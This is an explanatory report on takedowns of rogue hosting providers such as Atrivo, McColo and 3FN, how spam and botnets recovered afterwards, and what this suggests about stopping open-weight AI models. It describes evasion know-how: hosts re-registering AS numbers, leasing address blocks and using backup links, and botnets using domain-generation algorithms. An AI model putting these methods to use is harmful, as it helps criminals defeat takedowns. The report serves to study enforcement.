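# Takedowns of rogue hosting providers and how quickly illicit activity moved elsewhere

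## How hosting providers are connected and how a takedown is measured

A hosting provider, or host, is a company that rents out servers connected to the internet. When somebody complains, most hosts act against customers who send spam, spread malware or attack other computers. A minority do not, and since 2008 network operators, courts, police forces and sanctions authorities have tried to force these hosts offline. A takedown is any action that removes a host or its servers from the internet, whether by disconnection, court order, seizure or arrest. The question is how much illicit activity stops when a host that shelters it loses its connection, and for how long.

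People now ask this about AI too, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters), and small cloud companies and GPU rental firms supply that hardware to customers who don't own it. An order to stop such a model would have to reach those small providers as well as the few largest clouds. Nearly all the evidence on takedowns comes from cybercrime, so it can only indirectly suggest what such an order would achieve.

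### From the customer to the internet exchange

A criminal who wants a server rarely deals with the owner of the building that houses it. The customer may rent from a reseller, who rents in bulk from a host. The host keeps its machines in a data centre, which supplies space and power. The host also pays a larger network, called an upstream provider, to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Networks also connect at internet exchanges, which are shared facilities where they exchange traffic directly.

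A hosting provider may run its own autonomous system (AS), a network that announces its own routes to the internet under a registered number. An address block is a range of IP addresses that an AS announces as its own. The RFC Editor's *RFC 1930*, an internet standards document, defines an AS as a connected group of these blocks with a single, clearly defined routing policy. A small host can operate without an AS. According to Rutgers University's *Understanding Autonomous Systems*, a network with one connection and one address block should leave its routing to its provider. That provider can then disconnect the host without help from any other network. According to the exchange operator DE-CIX, a host with its own AS can buy from several upstream providers at once, so losing one need not disconnect it. The addresses it needs are cheap. DE-CIX gives 256 addresses as the smallest older-style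 (IPv4) block that networks will generally route, and $50 as the price of an address in 2023, so the smallest usable block cost about $12,800.

A bulletproof host is a hosting provider that knowingly tolerates abuse and resists or ignores complaints about it. Definitions differ in how much intent they require. *Bulletproof Defense*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies (2025), reserves the term for providers that knowingly and intentionally market their services to cybercriminals. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of abusive addresses, also includes hosts that merely avoid disconnecting such customers, according to *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025). "Bulletproof" is an advertising term, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre considers these companies as open to disruption as any other host (*"Bulletproof" hosting providers*, 2025). It estimates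 that action against them can disrupt hundreds to thousands of cybercriminals at once.

Some bulletproof hosts own everything from the building to the virtual machines. Arnold reports that most of those Spamhaus now tracks instead rent each part from a different company. They rent space in someone else's data centre, get connectivity through a reseller, lease addresses from brokers, and use a disposable shell company to sign the contracts. Owning a data centre was once an advantage, but it makes moving slow and expensive.

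Complaints can also get passed along these layers without result. In Arnold's sketch of a typical case, the data centre refers the complainant to a customer who rents space there, who in turn points to the owner of the server. The owner only rents out virtual machines and knows the offending client by an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. The upstream provider answers that it only routes packets. Some of these companies are telling the truth, since upstream providers may not know whom they serve. Others belong to the host, and Spamhaus knows of cases in which a supplier passed police requests on to the people under investigation.

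What a takedown achieves depends on where in the chain it lands.

| Link | What a takedown can remove | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | One account, or one operator by arrest | The host and its other customers |
| Reseller | The shopfront and its contract with the host | The servers, and customers free to sign up elsewhere |
| Host | The company, its staff and the servers it owns | Customers and their backups; infected machines in other places; leased address blocks, which go back to the broker |
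| Data centre | Space, power and any hardware that police seize | Staff, address blocks, and copies of the data kept elsewhere |
| Address broker | The leased address block | The servers and everything on them |
| Upstream provider | A route to the rest of the internet | Servers, data, staff and address blocks, all usable through another upstream provider |
| Internet exchange | Direct links to the networks that meet there | Paths through paid upstream providers |

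Hosts can repair several of these losses quickly. A host can obtain a new AS number in two to five business days, according to CISA, and then move its old address blocks to it, which defeats any filter that relied on the old number. Arnold describes hosts that go to the next broker when they lose a leased block. But in August 2025 a US-based bulletproof host bought the blocks it had been renting, apparently because it did not want to lose them.

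Another drawback of filtering a whole AS is that it blocks legitimate customers. Criminals often spread their servers over many networks, so those servers make up only a small part of each.

Displacement is the return of the same activity through another host, name or network after a takedown. Judging from the table, it is so common because action against a single link usually leaves the customers free and their data intact, and they only need to replace the missing part.

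### Control servers and sinkholes

For spam, the most important survivors of a takedown are the infected computers that send it, which were never in the host's data centre. A botnet is a set of infected computers that one operator controls remotely, and they take their orders from a control server. In *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, John, Moshchuk and colleagues ran captured botnet software in isolation at the University of Washington and recorded what it did. Typically, the infected computer sent a web request for work, received a task, carried it out, and sent another request to report which email addresses had proved valid, then repeated the cycle.

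The infected computers send the spam, while the control server only issues instructions and collects reports. In the most aggressive botnets, a single machine could send more than 1,500 messages a minute. The operator of the Srizbi botnet did not need a large host to run it, even though *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) estimated that the botnet had between 210,000 and 275,000 active machines on any given day in April 2008.

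A few botnets also sent most spam. Over 50 days in March and April 2008, John and colleagues traced 79% of the spam that reached their university to six botnets, and 35% to Srizbi alone. A year later, the security company Marshal8e6 attributed about 75% of spam to five botnets, as reported in Virus Bulletin's *Five botnets responsible for 75% of spam sent* (2009). Ten address ranges contained 57% of the control servers that John and colleagues observed, and one range served four botnets. Several botnets had the control server's numerical address written into the software on each infected machine. Copies of Rustock, one of these botnets, used the same address for 164 days.

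A large share of the world's spam could therefore depend on one small host with a few key customers. This became clear in November 2008, when upstream providers disconnected the Californian host McColo and spam collapsed.

Some botnets are less exposed. Kraken, another of the six, generated a sequence of domain names and tried each until one worked, so its operator could move the control server at will. *Master of Puppets* (2015), a study of the Cutwail botnet, notes that some botnets have no control server. Their machines pass orders among themselves, so disconnecting any single host does not shut them down.

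A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive connections from infected computers that would otherwise go to the malware's control server. Defenders usually take over a domain name and redirect it to the sinkhole, according to *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022) by Shadowserver, a security organisation that runs many sinkholes. Since March 2025, Shadowserver has redirected nearly 3 million devices infected with Badbox malware to sinkholes, NCSC Ireland reports.

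Conficker, a worm that spread from late 2008, shows how much work a sinkhole can take. According to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), infected machines tried 250 newly generated domain names every day. The defenders had to register or block every name, because the attackers could regain contact by registering just one. In March 2009 the defenders twice made small errors, and the attackers reached part of the botnet and installed a new version of the software that generated 50,000 names a day.

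The defenders persisted, and the attackers eventually abandoned the botnet, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. A sinkhole cuts infected machines off from their operator without removing the malware, so a botnet can resume work if its operator finds a way to reconnect.

Sinkholes can also be used to measure infections, because they log every machine that contacts them. These logs have few false positives, since uninfected machines rarely have reason to contact a sinkhole. However, the logs cover only one botnet, as *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) cautions about the Conficker data. They also count IP addresses rather than machines, and many internet providers give a home computer a new address every few days or even daily. Asghari and colleagues warn that a count of addresses can be wrong by a factor of ten within days.

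### Depth, recovery time and the share that never returns

Takedowns can be compared on three measures. The depth of the fall is the percentage drop from the level of activity before the takedown to the lowest level after it. Recovery time is the time from the takedown until the measured activity returns to its earlier level. The share that never returns is the part of the original activity, sites or customers that has not reappeared anywhere by the end of the observations. Some of this share may still return later, so a longer observation period gives stronger evidence that it is permanently gone.

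Spam can drop sharply after a takedown but recover quickly. After Real Host, a provider in Riga, was disconnected on 1 August 2009, total spam fell by 38% and was back to normal within a few days, according to figures from the security company MessageLabs in Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009).

A hypothetical example shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose the world's spam runs at 100 million messages a day, of which 60 million depend on control servers at one host. A takedown stops all 60 million, so the depth is 60%. Twenty weeks later the total is back at 100 million, so the recovery time is twenty weeks. But only 30 million of those messages come from the host's former customers, who have found new servers. Spam from unrelated senders has grown from 40 million to 70 million. The total therefore hides the fact that half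 of the host's spam has not returned. If the unrelated spam would have grown anyway, the total without the takedown would now be 130 million, and the actual total is 23% below that. A company that used to get only a fifth of its spam through this host would have recorded an initial fall of 20%.

A botnet's share of spam can differ greatly between sites. Using the same detection method at both sites, Mori and colleagues attributed 15% of the spam at the University of Wisconsin in April 2008 to Srizbi, and 37% at a company in Tokyo. They suspected that the spammers had harvested addresses unevenly. Removing Srizbi completely would have reduced spam by more than twice as large a percentage in Tokyo as in Wisconsin.

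Spam counts also depend on where an organisation takes them. Clayton (2009) found in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that cruder checks at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers had been discarding between 32% and 56% of spam before it reached the content filters, so a count taken at the filters missed much of what the botnets sent. On a mailing list for network operators, Kelly (2008) reported in *McColo and SPAM* a dramatic decrease in spam after the 2008 disconnection, but another operator, with more than two million messages a day, had seen no decrease.

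Activity also varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the season. A chart that Kelly posted showed spam rising by day, falling at night and dropping sharply on Saturdays, so comparing a Friday with the next day would show a fall even without a takedown. Longer cycles are harder to correct for. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied police seizures of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it fails. Police tend to time these operations for Christmas, when attacks often dip anyway. The researchers fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of an event from the long-term trend and the usual monthly pattern. In data from one network of decoy servers, their coefficients imply that weekly attacks ran about 39% below expectation after the seizures of December 2022. They also imply a dip of about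 37% at Christmas 2021, when there had been no seizures. A second decoy network showed no significant dip that Christmas, which is a good reason not to rely on any single dataset.

Underlying trends distort the results in both directions. If activity was already falling, a takedown appears to have caused a decline that it did not cause. Quarterman, in *FireEye's Ozdok Botnet Takedown In Spam Blocklists and Volume*, found a slight drop in the number of blocklisted addresses on one large network after a botnet takedown in November 2009, but that number was already trending downward. A rising baseline makes recovery look faster and more complete than it was. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* found reductions in 87% of the regions that sent spam, while the number of sources identified as spammers kept rising.

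Illicit activity may also change form after a takedown, so the measured effect depends on what the observer counts. Vu and colleagues found that visits to the attack-for-hire sites that came back stayed 80 to 90% below their level before the first seizures, although the volume of attacks recovered in about six weeks. New sites or other methods of attack may have filled the gap. Arnold describes a long-running bulletproof host in the Netherlands that police raided in 2020. It largely cleared its network of malware, phishing and botnet control servers, and appears to have since restricted its customers to pirated content and similar material that attracts less scrutiny. A count of control servers on that network would show a large and lasting fall, even though the host never closed.

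## McColo, disconnected by its upstream providers in 2008

McColo Corp. rented out servers from an office tower in San Jose, California. It announced only four address blocks, and *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) linked all four to illicit activity. The people who controlled McColo were in Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. On 11 November 2008 its two upstream providers cut it off, and by most measures the world's spam fell by more than half. Spam volume took roughly three to four months to recover, depending on the source.

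### Atrivo, seven weeks earlier

Network operators had already tried the same method on Atrivo, a San Francisco host that also traded as Intercage. According to clicksknow's *Accused of Tolerating Scammers, an ISP Goes Dark* (2008), researchers published a white paper in August 2008 that classed 78% of the domains and mail servers on Atrivo's network as hostile. Several upstream providers then dropped the company. Pacific Internet Exchange took it on at the last minute, and on 12 September Spamhaus added Pacific to a blocklist that filtered mail for about 1.5 billion mailboxes. Pacific ended the service on the night of 20 September. Atrivo's president said Pacific had given no reason, but he suspected pressure from Spamhaus.

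Spam fell only briefly. MessageLabs measured a drop of 8%, according to iTnews' *Intercage demise causes spam levels to fall*. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reported that IronPort, an email security company owned by Cisco, saw a significant drop that was gone within three days. The botnets' operators only had to direct their infected machines to a new control server, which MessageLabs estimated took them a matter of days, according to a blog post titled *MessageLabs* (2008).

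Much of Atrivo's business had also left before it was disconnected. On the day of the disconnection, Ferguson (2008) warned other network operators in *Atrivo/Intercage* that many of the company's address blocks had already moved to other networks. Two days later, Atrivo itself was back online through another provider, UnitedLayer (Wall and Ferguson, 2008, *YAY! Re*). Some of its former customers had moved to McColo by then or soon would. Investigators told Spamhaus that many of the control servers at McColo had started out at Atrivo.

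### The disconnection and the hours on Telia

Researchers had complained about McColo for two years. Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro, one of ten researchers who documented McColo's customers, said McColo would at most change the address of one offending domain, according to Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* (2008). The customers ran botnets, fake security products and child abuse sites. One server held the details of more than 500,000 stolen bank and card accounts. The Washington Post's *Answers Trickle Out as Spammer Networks Remain Compromised* (2008) reported that other servers ran programs that collected email addresses from websites, and that an anti-spam project traced more than 30 million messages to addresses gathered this way.

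Washington Post reporter Brian Krebs spent four months collecting the security industry's evidence on McColo. On Monday 10 November he sent it to the companies managing more than 90% of McColo's connection to the internet, according to an extract that Ferguson (2008) forwarded to network operators in *McColo*. Hurricane Electric, one of the two upstream providers, looked at the evidence and ended its service within the hour, its marketing director told Krebs (quoted in Dark Reading's *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*). The other, Global Crossing, also withdrew but declined to comment. IronPort saw the connection end at 1.30 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday.

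No court ordered McColo's disconnection. As Ferguson pointed out, upstream providers may end a contract when a customer breaks its terms. A week after the disconnection, nobody had charged McColo with a crime.

McColo still had its servers and needed only one new connection to use them. On Saturday 15 November, a bandwidth reseller called Giglinx linked it to the Swedish carrier TeliaSonera, which had a router in San Jose. Spamhaus assumed that the reseller had not heard about the disconnection. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control*, McColo had arranged the link earlier as a backup. Softpedia's *A few hours of uptime were enough for the online crooks* reports that Ross Thomas of the security company Sophos and others wrote to TeliaSonera, whose head of security replied within hours that disconnection had begun. One network operator still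 found McColo's routes arriving through an internet exchange in Los Angeles after that, and filtered them by hand.

The connection lasted about 12 hours according to the report Slashdot quotes, or "a few hours" according to Spamhaus. McColo's customers used the time to leave. Trend Micro saw data flowing from McColo to servers in Russia at up to 15 megabytes a second. At that rate, customers could have moved about 650 gigabytes in 12 hours, but the total was probably lower because 15 megabytes a second was the peak.

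The operators of Rustock used the old control servers to send their infected machines the address of a new one in Russia. Machines that received the message no longer depended on McColo. Researchers at the security company FireEye thought thousands had probably switched, according to eWeek's *McColo shutdown strands tons of zombies*. The immediate effect on spam was small. In *McColo*, a second thread on the network operators' mailing list, Chris Lewis put Rustock and another botnet, Mega-D, at more than 95% below their usual output that weekend. Srizbi had briefly reached perhaps a tenth of its old level and then gone quiet.

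### How far spam fell

According to Spamhaus, published estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. IronPort gave three different figures within three days, one of which Krebs reported in *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (2008). Google's review of the year's spam, *2008* (2009), put the fall at 70%. Marshal8e6 gave the same figure, according to Hines's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (2008).

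| Measured by | What it compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| IronPort, in Computerworld | 11 November with the October average (112 billion messages a day against 190 billion) | 41% |
| IronPort, in Computerworld | Thursday 13 November with Monday 10 November | 58% |
| IronPort, in Krebs | Tuesday evening with the level before the disconnection | about 66% |
| Spamhaus | All attempts to deliver spam, including those that blocklists refused | about 60% |
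| The Washington Post | Junk email just before and just after the disconnection | about 65% |
| Google | Spam sent to its business customers | 70% |
| Marshal8e6, in Hines | All the spam it received | 70% |

The iTnews headline *Spam volumes drop 75 percent in a day* gave a still higher figure, although the article cites IronPort's figure of almost two thirds. Krebs had reported that McColo's customers were responsible for more than 75% of the world's spam, and the headline writer may have confused that share with the fall. The two can differ because a botnet can have some of its control servers elsewhere, and spammers who rent one botnet can move to another.

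IronPort's three figures differ partly because they have different baselines. The lowest compares one day with a monthly average, and that day may include the hours before the disconnection. The choice of day mattered because a few large senders made daily spam volumes swing widely before McColo went down.

The wider range, from 5% to 90%, depends more on where people counted. Many mail servers check the sender's address against a blocklist before they accept a message, and these lists already contained most of the infected machines. Spamhaus argued that the low figures came from organisations that counted only the spam that got past the blocklists. Suppose a company receives 1,000 spam messages a day, 600 of them from McColo's botnets. Its blocklist stops 95% of those 600 and half of the other 400, so 230 messages get through. When the botnets stop sending, 200 still get through. Attempted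 deliveries have fallen by 60%, but delivered spam has fallen by only 13%. Spamhaus advised anyone whose delivered spam had dropped by more than 30% to start using a blocklist, since the improvement would not last.

Spamhaus had its own blocklists to promote, but Clayton found some independent support for its explanation at the British internet provider, whose customers were a mix of individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. The study covers seven weeks of incoming mail, from 6 October to 24 November 2008. Spam fell sharply after the Tuesday of the sixth week, and its large daily swings nearly disappeared. Legitimate mail held fairly steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so the drop in spam did not come from a general drop in email or a counting error.

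Two of the provider's simpler defences became much less useful after the disconnection. For a few customers, the provider rejected any message sent to an address that did not exist. This rule had discarded 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection, but afterwards it discarded about 50,000 a day, roughly 94% below the peak. The botnets had presumably been guessing addresses or using poor lists. The provider also used a blocklist for a small group of customers, and the amount of spam it caught fell by a larger percentage than spam as a whole. That comparison covers only the first half of November because the provider had been adjusting the blocklist rule.

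In a blog post about the study, Clayton asked whether the shutdown had only removed spam that was easy to block. The provider's overall figures suggest that it had not. Its early checks stopped between 32% and 56% of spam before the disconnection, and the share settled at around 43% afterwards, near the middle of the earlier range. The spam that disappeared was easier than average for certain rules to catch, but not clearly easier for the whole system. The data end on 24 November, one day before Srizbi's operators regained contact with their machines, so they cannot show any recovery that followed.

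*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* found reductions in spam in 87% of the regions sending it, as one would expect if a single building in San Jose had been directing infected machines all over the world. But by the time DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues published the study in 2009, the volume had returned to its earlier level. Using a security vendor's reputation data, they also found fewer actual spammers. This decline is hard to reconcile with the steady growth in identified sources, unless that count is cumulative and includes machines no longer active. Growth in new sources would fit a prediction by Spamhaus that operators who had lost their old machines would have to infect many more.

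### Which botnets came back

Two weeks after the disconnection, spam was rising again. *Spam levels bounce back* (Martin, 2008) reports that IronPort put it at under half its previous level and MessageLabs at around two thirds. The botnets sending it had recovered to very different degrees.

Cutwail had never gone away, and its owners seem to have used the gap to send more spam, according to an email from Matt Sergeant of MessageLabs quoted in *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* (Prince, 2008). Warezov, whose control servers were not at McColo, had also grown by 21 November. Asprox, a smaller botnet that had lost its servers, was back within ten days. Sergeant described both changes in *Botnet Operators Likely to Change Tactics in Wake of McColo, Intercage ISP* (Prince, 2008). The growth of Cutwail and Warezov replaced some of the missing spam without any McColo customer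 having to recover.

Rustock's operators had saved part of their botnet during the hours McColo was online through Telia. On 25 November Sergeant described it as "back with a vengeance" (quoted by Prince). Two weeks later Marshal8e6 thought it had gone quiet again, but any lull was temporary. Rustock was still sending one to two thousand messages a second in March 2011, when a takedown organised by Microsoft cut the rate to one or two a second, according to Krebs on Security (2011).

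Mega-D's operators took about three weeks to set up new control servers and reconnect their infected machines. By 8 December the botnet was sending up to 48% of the spam in Marshal8e6's traps, according to the company's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown* (2008), although total spam was still only about 40% of its September level. The operators had also rewritten much of the software, and its messages now used templates that the researchers knew from Rustock. The researchers suspected that one group had copied the other, or that the same people ran both.

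Srizbi was the botnet most exposed to the disconnection. It sent spam for a commercial service called Reactor Mailer, whose users wrote campaigns for the infected machines to deliver. Stern, who worked at IronPort, estimated that at its peak the service sent 60% of the world's spam, as many as 80 billion messages a day. The service rented at least 25 servers from McColo and was apparently the host's largest customer. All the servers were in one data centre and one address block, which Stern called a critical error. On 18 November FireEye counted more than 450,000 infected machines still trying to reach them.

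Srizbi's developers had prepared for the loss of their control servers. Infected machines that were cut off fell back on an algorithm that generated new domain names, as Kraken's did, and the names changed every three days.

FireEye's researchers extracted the algorithm from the software and began to register the domain names before the botnet's operators could. *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008) reports that they bought a couple of hundred. They stopped when the company could no longer afford to continue. The operators registered the next five names and regained contact with the botnet on the evening of Tuesday 25 November, the same day Sergeant had pronounced Srizbi "completely defunct".

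The new control servers were mostly in Estonia. Infected machines that reached them received a software update containing the new addresses, then orders to send spam in Russian, probably as a test. Roughly 100,000 machines could have connected during the 13 hours or so that the servers were up, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008), though many were probably switched off. Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet* identified the host as Starline Web Services, a very small company in Tallinn. Starline removed the control servers, and Estonia's national computer emergency team described the company as responsive to complaints. One server in Frankfurt stayed online for the time being.

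FireEye's Alex Lanstein believed that the quick action in Estonia had averted a flood of spam, but it may only have delayed one. In Stern's data, Srizbi was back at 60% of all spam by early February 2009, and total spam had returned to its level before the shutdown. Stern attributes this recovery to the move to Estonia but doesn't mention the disconnection there, so it remains unclear how the operators went from one server in Frankfurt to a full recovery. According to unconfirmed rumours, they had retrieved their machines from the data centre in San Jose.

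On 10 February Microsoft tried something other than a takedown, adding Srizbi to its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which removes known malware from Windows computers. Within weeks the tool had cleaned nearly all the infected machines, and the operators apparently made no attempt to recover the rest. By Stern's measure, the world's spam dropped back to its level of June 2007, before Srizbi appeared.

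Google's figures show a slower recovery and no such collapse. In late January 2009, Google reported that spam had grown by 156% since November. If that growth is counted from the low point after a 70% fall, spam was at about 77% of its old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dated the full recovery to the second half of March, 18 to 20 weeks after the disconnection. Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, rounded this to four months. Computerworld's *Spam recovers from knockout blow* reported that data from SpamCop, a blocklist operator, also showed a rebound.

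The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Stern wrote on 25 March that, by IronPort's count, spam had recovered by early February and then fallen steeply. In the same month, Google reported that its customers' spam had returned to the previous November's level after a quarter of unusually strong growth. Both companies filtered mail for large numbers of businesses, but Srizbi's messages may have made up a smaller part of what Google's customers received. Google would then have seen less of an early recovery driven by Srizbi, and less of the fall that followed. On either account, recovery took between about 12 and 20 weeks, compared with three days after Atrivo.

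### Arrests, evidence and infected machines

On 12 November, in *McColo*, a post to the network operators' mailing list, Hinckley wrote that the shutdown looked "more like a lost opportunity than a great success". Nobody had arrested the people who ran the botnets, and if the FBI had been investigating them, its target had just gone offline. More than a million computers were still infected, and Hinckley expected them to be sending spam again within a week. Hinckley thought a better operation would have cut the connections and arrested the operators at the same time, and perhaps used the control servers to free the infected machines permanently.

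Some of the replies defended acting quickly. Nicholas Newman, a computer crime specialist at the US National White Collar Crime Center, described a state police force in which two people did almost all the computer forensics and needed about six months for one computer. Newman imagined the alternative, in which police seize a host's data and bring charges five years later while the business carries on from its backups. Newman would still have preferred researchers to hand over their evidence first, so that police could make arrests before the disconnection, but guessed that nobody had notified the police. Another participant in the thread, which Ferguson had started, warned against assuming this and said that such information had repeatedly gone to the authorities.

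It was also unclear what police could have charged McColo with. John Bambenek, a security researcher, thought the company had mainly hosted other people's crimes and ignored them, which might carry only minor penalties. In DShield's *Thoughts on Security Intelligence (McColo Corp alleged spam/malware host knocked offline)*, Bambenek conceded that criminals who lose a host go elsewhere, but argued that moving costs them money, as does protecting themselves against the next disconnection. Watching them indefinitely does not help the people whose identities they steal in the meantime. Bambenek thought only more prosecutions and higher costs for criminals would work in the long run.

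Critics plausibly worried that the shutdown had lost evidence, but they had little proof. Spamhaus, which welcomed the shutdown, said it could only assume that any police investigations had been sidelined. Neither Spamhaus nor Hinckley named a case that had suffered. The transfer to Russia on Saturday 15 November is a more concrete example. If police had seized the servers on the Tuesday before, they would have had whatever McColo's customers copied out in that transfer. But a seizure would have needed a warrant, and in the two years of complaints no one had obtained one that led to the servers' removal.

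The argument about the infected machines is much stronger. Hinckley expected the botnets to return too soon, since the main ones needed two weeks or more, but he was right about how they would return. Srizbi, Rustock and Mega-D all came back by reconnecting computers that were already infected. For two weeks those computers were unusually easy to find, because they were searching for a control server and FireEye could observe the searches. FireEye's chief security content officer, Fengmin Gong, told Keizer that registering the domain names was only a way to gain time to clean the machines. At that point the company was still discussing with Microsoft, VeriSign and others how to reach the owners of about 100,000 of them.

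Three months later, Microsoft's tool cleaned the infected machines and ended Srizbi, which had survived the loss of all its servers at McColo. Had Microsoft released the same update in December, it might have reached many machines while their operators were still struggling to regain control, though the update may not have been ready by then. Stern concluded that attacking control servers alone was not an effective long-term method and recommended combining it with cleaning infected machines, but cautioned that it was too early to judge how long the clean-up would last. Even a lasting clean-up might not have kept total spam down, because other senders had made up the difference by the end of March, if Google's figures are right.

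Waiting for a better plan would have meant more spam in the meantime. At IronPort's October average of 190 billion messages a day, a 60% fall spared the world's mail servers about 1.1 trillion messages in the first ten days. Filters would have stopped many of those anyway, so people who read email benefited less, but they did benefit. The disconnection also didn't prevent anyone from cleaning up the infected machines afterwards.

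Hinckley also predicted that so many operations would never again gather in one place. Other observers expected the same. Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks thought that operators would hide control servers on infected home computers or have those computers relay commands to one another, according to Prince. By March 2009 Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less spam, or were holding back their existing ones to avoid drawing attention to another host. Later takedowns did have less effect. When a US court order closed the host 3FN in 2009, spam was back in less than a month, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010).

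## 3FN, closed by a US court order in 2009

3FN, short for Triple Fiber Network, was the trading name of Pricewert LLC, a host with servers in San Jose. In June 2009, seven months after McColo's upstream providers had dropped it voluntarily, a federal judge ordered 3FN's suppliers to disconnect it at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The law professor Ramasastry (2009) noted in *The FTC Goes to Court to Ban a Rogue Web Host* that the agency had never before tried to stop a large host. The order took 3FN's servers offline and put them under lock, but spam fell much less than after McColo's disconnection, and the main botnet affected was sending again within hours.

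### The evidence

According to the FTC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2009), Pricewert was an Oregon company with an address in Belize City, and its only members were two Belizean companies at the same address. The employees the FTC could locate were in Ukraine or Estonia.

Some of the evidence against 3FN came from McColo. While investigating break-ins at NASA, Special Agent Sean Zadig copied several of McColo's servers under a search warrant. One held logs of instant messages in Russian, and Zadig matched two of the account numbers to 3FN's head of programming and a senior project manager. In July 2008 a customer had told the head of programming about a botnet of 200,000 machines, about 20,000 of them online, and the two agreed to set it up the next day. In a 2010 presentation, an FTC official called the logs "arguably the most important evidence in the case".

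The FTC also filed statements from outside experts and from its own investigator.

| Witness | Main findings about 3FN |
|---|---|
| NASA | 22 attacks on its computers, and more than $14,000 in repairs |
| University of Alabama at Birmingham | More than 40 possible child abuse sites, as well as fake antivirus products, illegal pharmacies and pirated software |
| National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | More than 500 confirmed reports of apparent child abuse images, from 2004 onwards |
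| Spamhaus | More than 70 complaints sent since 2005, and control servers at 17 addresses between November 2008 and March 2009 |
| Shadowserver | 4,576 distinct malware programs that used 3FN's servers for control, and 311 addresses involved in malicious activity, between January 2008 and May 2009 |
| Symantec | More than 600 addresses that launched attacks within six months |
| FTC investigator | Malicious code from eight visits to 3FN's sites |

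The number of malware programs shows how heavily criminals used 3FN, but Spamhaus had better evidence of what the host's managers knew. Spamhaus's founder, Steve Linford, said 3FN would remove an offending site, wait for Spamhaus to take the address off its blocklist, and then restore the site. 3FN also told Spamhaus that it had shut down the control servers, although Shadowserver's data showed at least five still running.

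Whether Pricewert knew what its customers were doing mattered because US law generally protects hosts from liability for what their customers publish. The FTC argued that a host loses this protection if it takes part in the harmful conduct. Computerwoche's *Spam drops 15 percent after FTC Pricewert takedown* reports that Pricewert blamed bad customers. The company never defended itself in court, so the evidence never went through a trial.

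### How the order bound 3FN's suppliers

The FTC sued under a law against unfair business practices. It had to show that 3FN caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Ramasastry points out that the government does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt in a civil case like this.

The FTC filed its complaint under seal on 1 June 2009 and asked the judge to act without hearing from Pricewert. It warned that a company with advance notice would probably move its customers' content to other providers. Criminal investigators planned to search the data centre around 3 June, and the agency wanted to serve its order at the same time. Judge Ronald Whyte of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) on 2 June.

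The complaint named only Pricewert, not the companies that connected and housed its servers. To bind those companies, the FTC relied on a federal rule that extends an injunction to anyone who knows of it and acts together with the defendant. The order treated any data centre or upstream provider that kept serving Pricewert after receiving notice as Pricewert's representative, so those that refused to disconnect 3FN risked contempt of court. An Arizona court had issued a similar order in 2006 against companies hosting the equipment of an alleged spammer.

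The order gave the suppliers detailed instructions:

- Data centres had to disconnect Pricewert's servers, secure the area around them and cancel its staff's access passes.
- Upstream providers had to cut its connections, suspend the IP addresses they had assigned to it and not reassign them.
- Both had to keep their records, act without warning Pricewert, and let FTC staff in to check that they had complied.

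McColo had kept its servers and got back online for several hours through a backup link. The court order made it much harder for 3FN to do the same. A reseller that did not know about the order would not have been bound by it, but still could not have reconnected servers that the data centre had locked away.

The order also froze Pricewert's assets and required the company to bring its foreign funds to the United States and to produce financial statements within five days. According to the court's *Order on Motions for Default Judgment and for Appointment of Liquidating Receiver* (2010), the suppliers complied, and Pricewert's servers at three San Jose data centres went offline. Pricewert did not comply. Ramasastry had expected this because the court had no easy way to enforce its demands abroad.

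On 15 June the court's *Preliminary Injunction* (2009) extended the disconnection until the end of the case. A man calling himself Pricewert's authorised representative had indicated that someone would attend the hearing, but nobody came.

### Lawful customers and the liquidation

The order shut more than 15,000 websites, according to Ramasastry. Some belonged to people with no apparent connection to crime, although the FTC had told the judge that only 3FN and its criminal customers benefited from its business. These owners had no warning, because a notice to customers could have alerted Pricewert. By 5 June, letters from two of them had led the judge to order the FTC to propose a remedy. More than 20 had written by the hearing on 15 June. One, Suren Ter-Saakov, claimed to be losing thousands of dollars a day.

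In response, the FTC proposed a receiver, a neutral administrator who would take control of the servers and return lawful customers' data. The court's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009) appointed the firm Robb Evans & Associates, with an initial $25,000 from the FTC. Customers had to pay for the copying of their data and certify that they owned it, had no other copy and knew of nothing harmful in it. If the receiver found illegal material on a server, it had to stop work on that server, even if a lawful customer's files were also there.

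The receiver got 59 claims, and by January 2010 all but three of the claimants had their data. Two of the three had not put up security for the costs, and the third was Ter-Saakov's company, which was in a dispute with the receiver. 3FN probably had more than 59 lawful customers. Those with their own backups had no reason to file a claim, and the judge suspected that language barriers had kept others from doing so.

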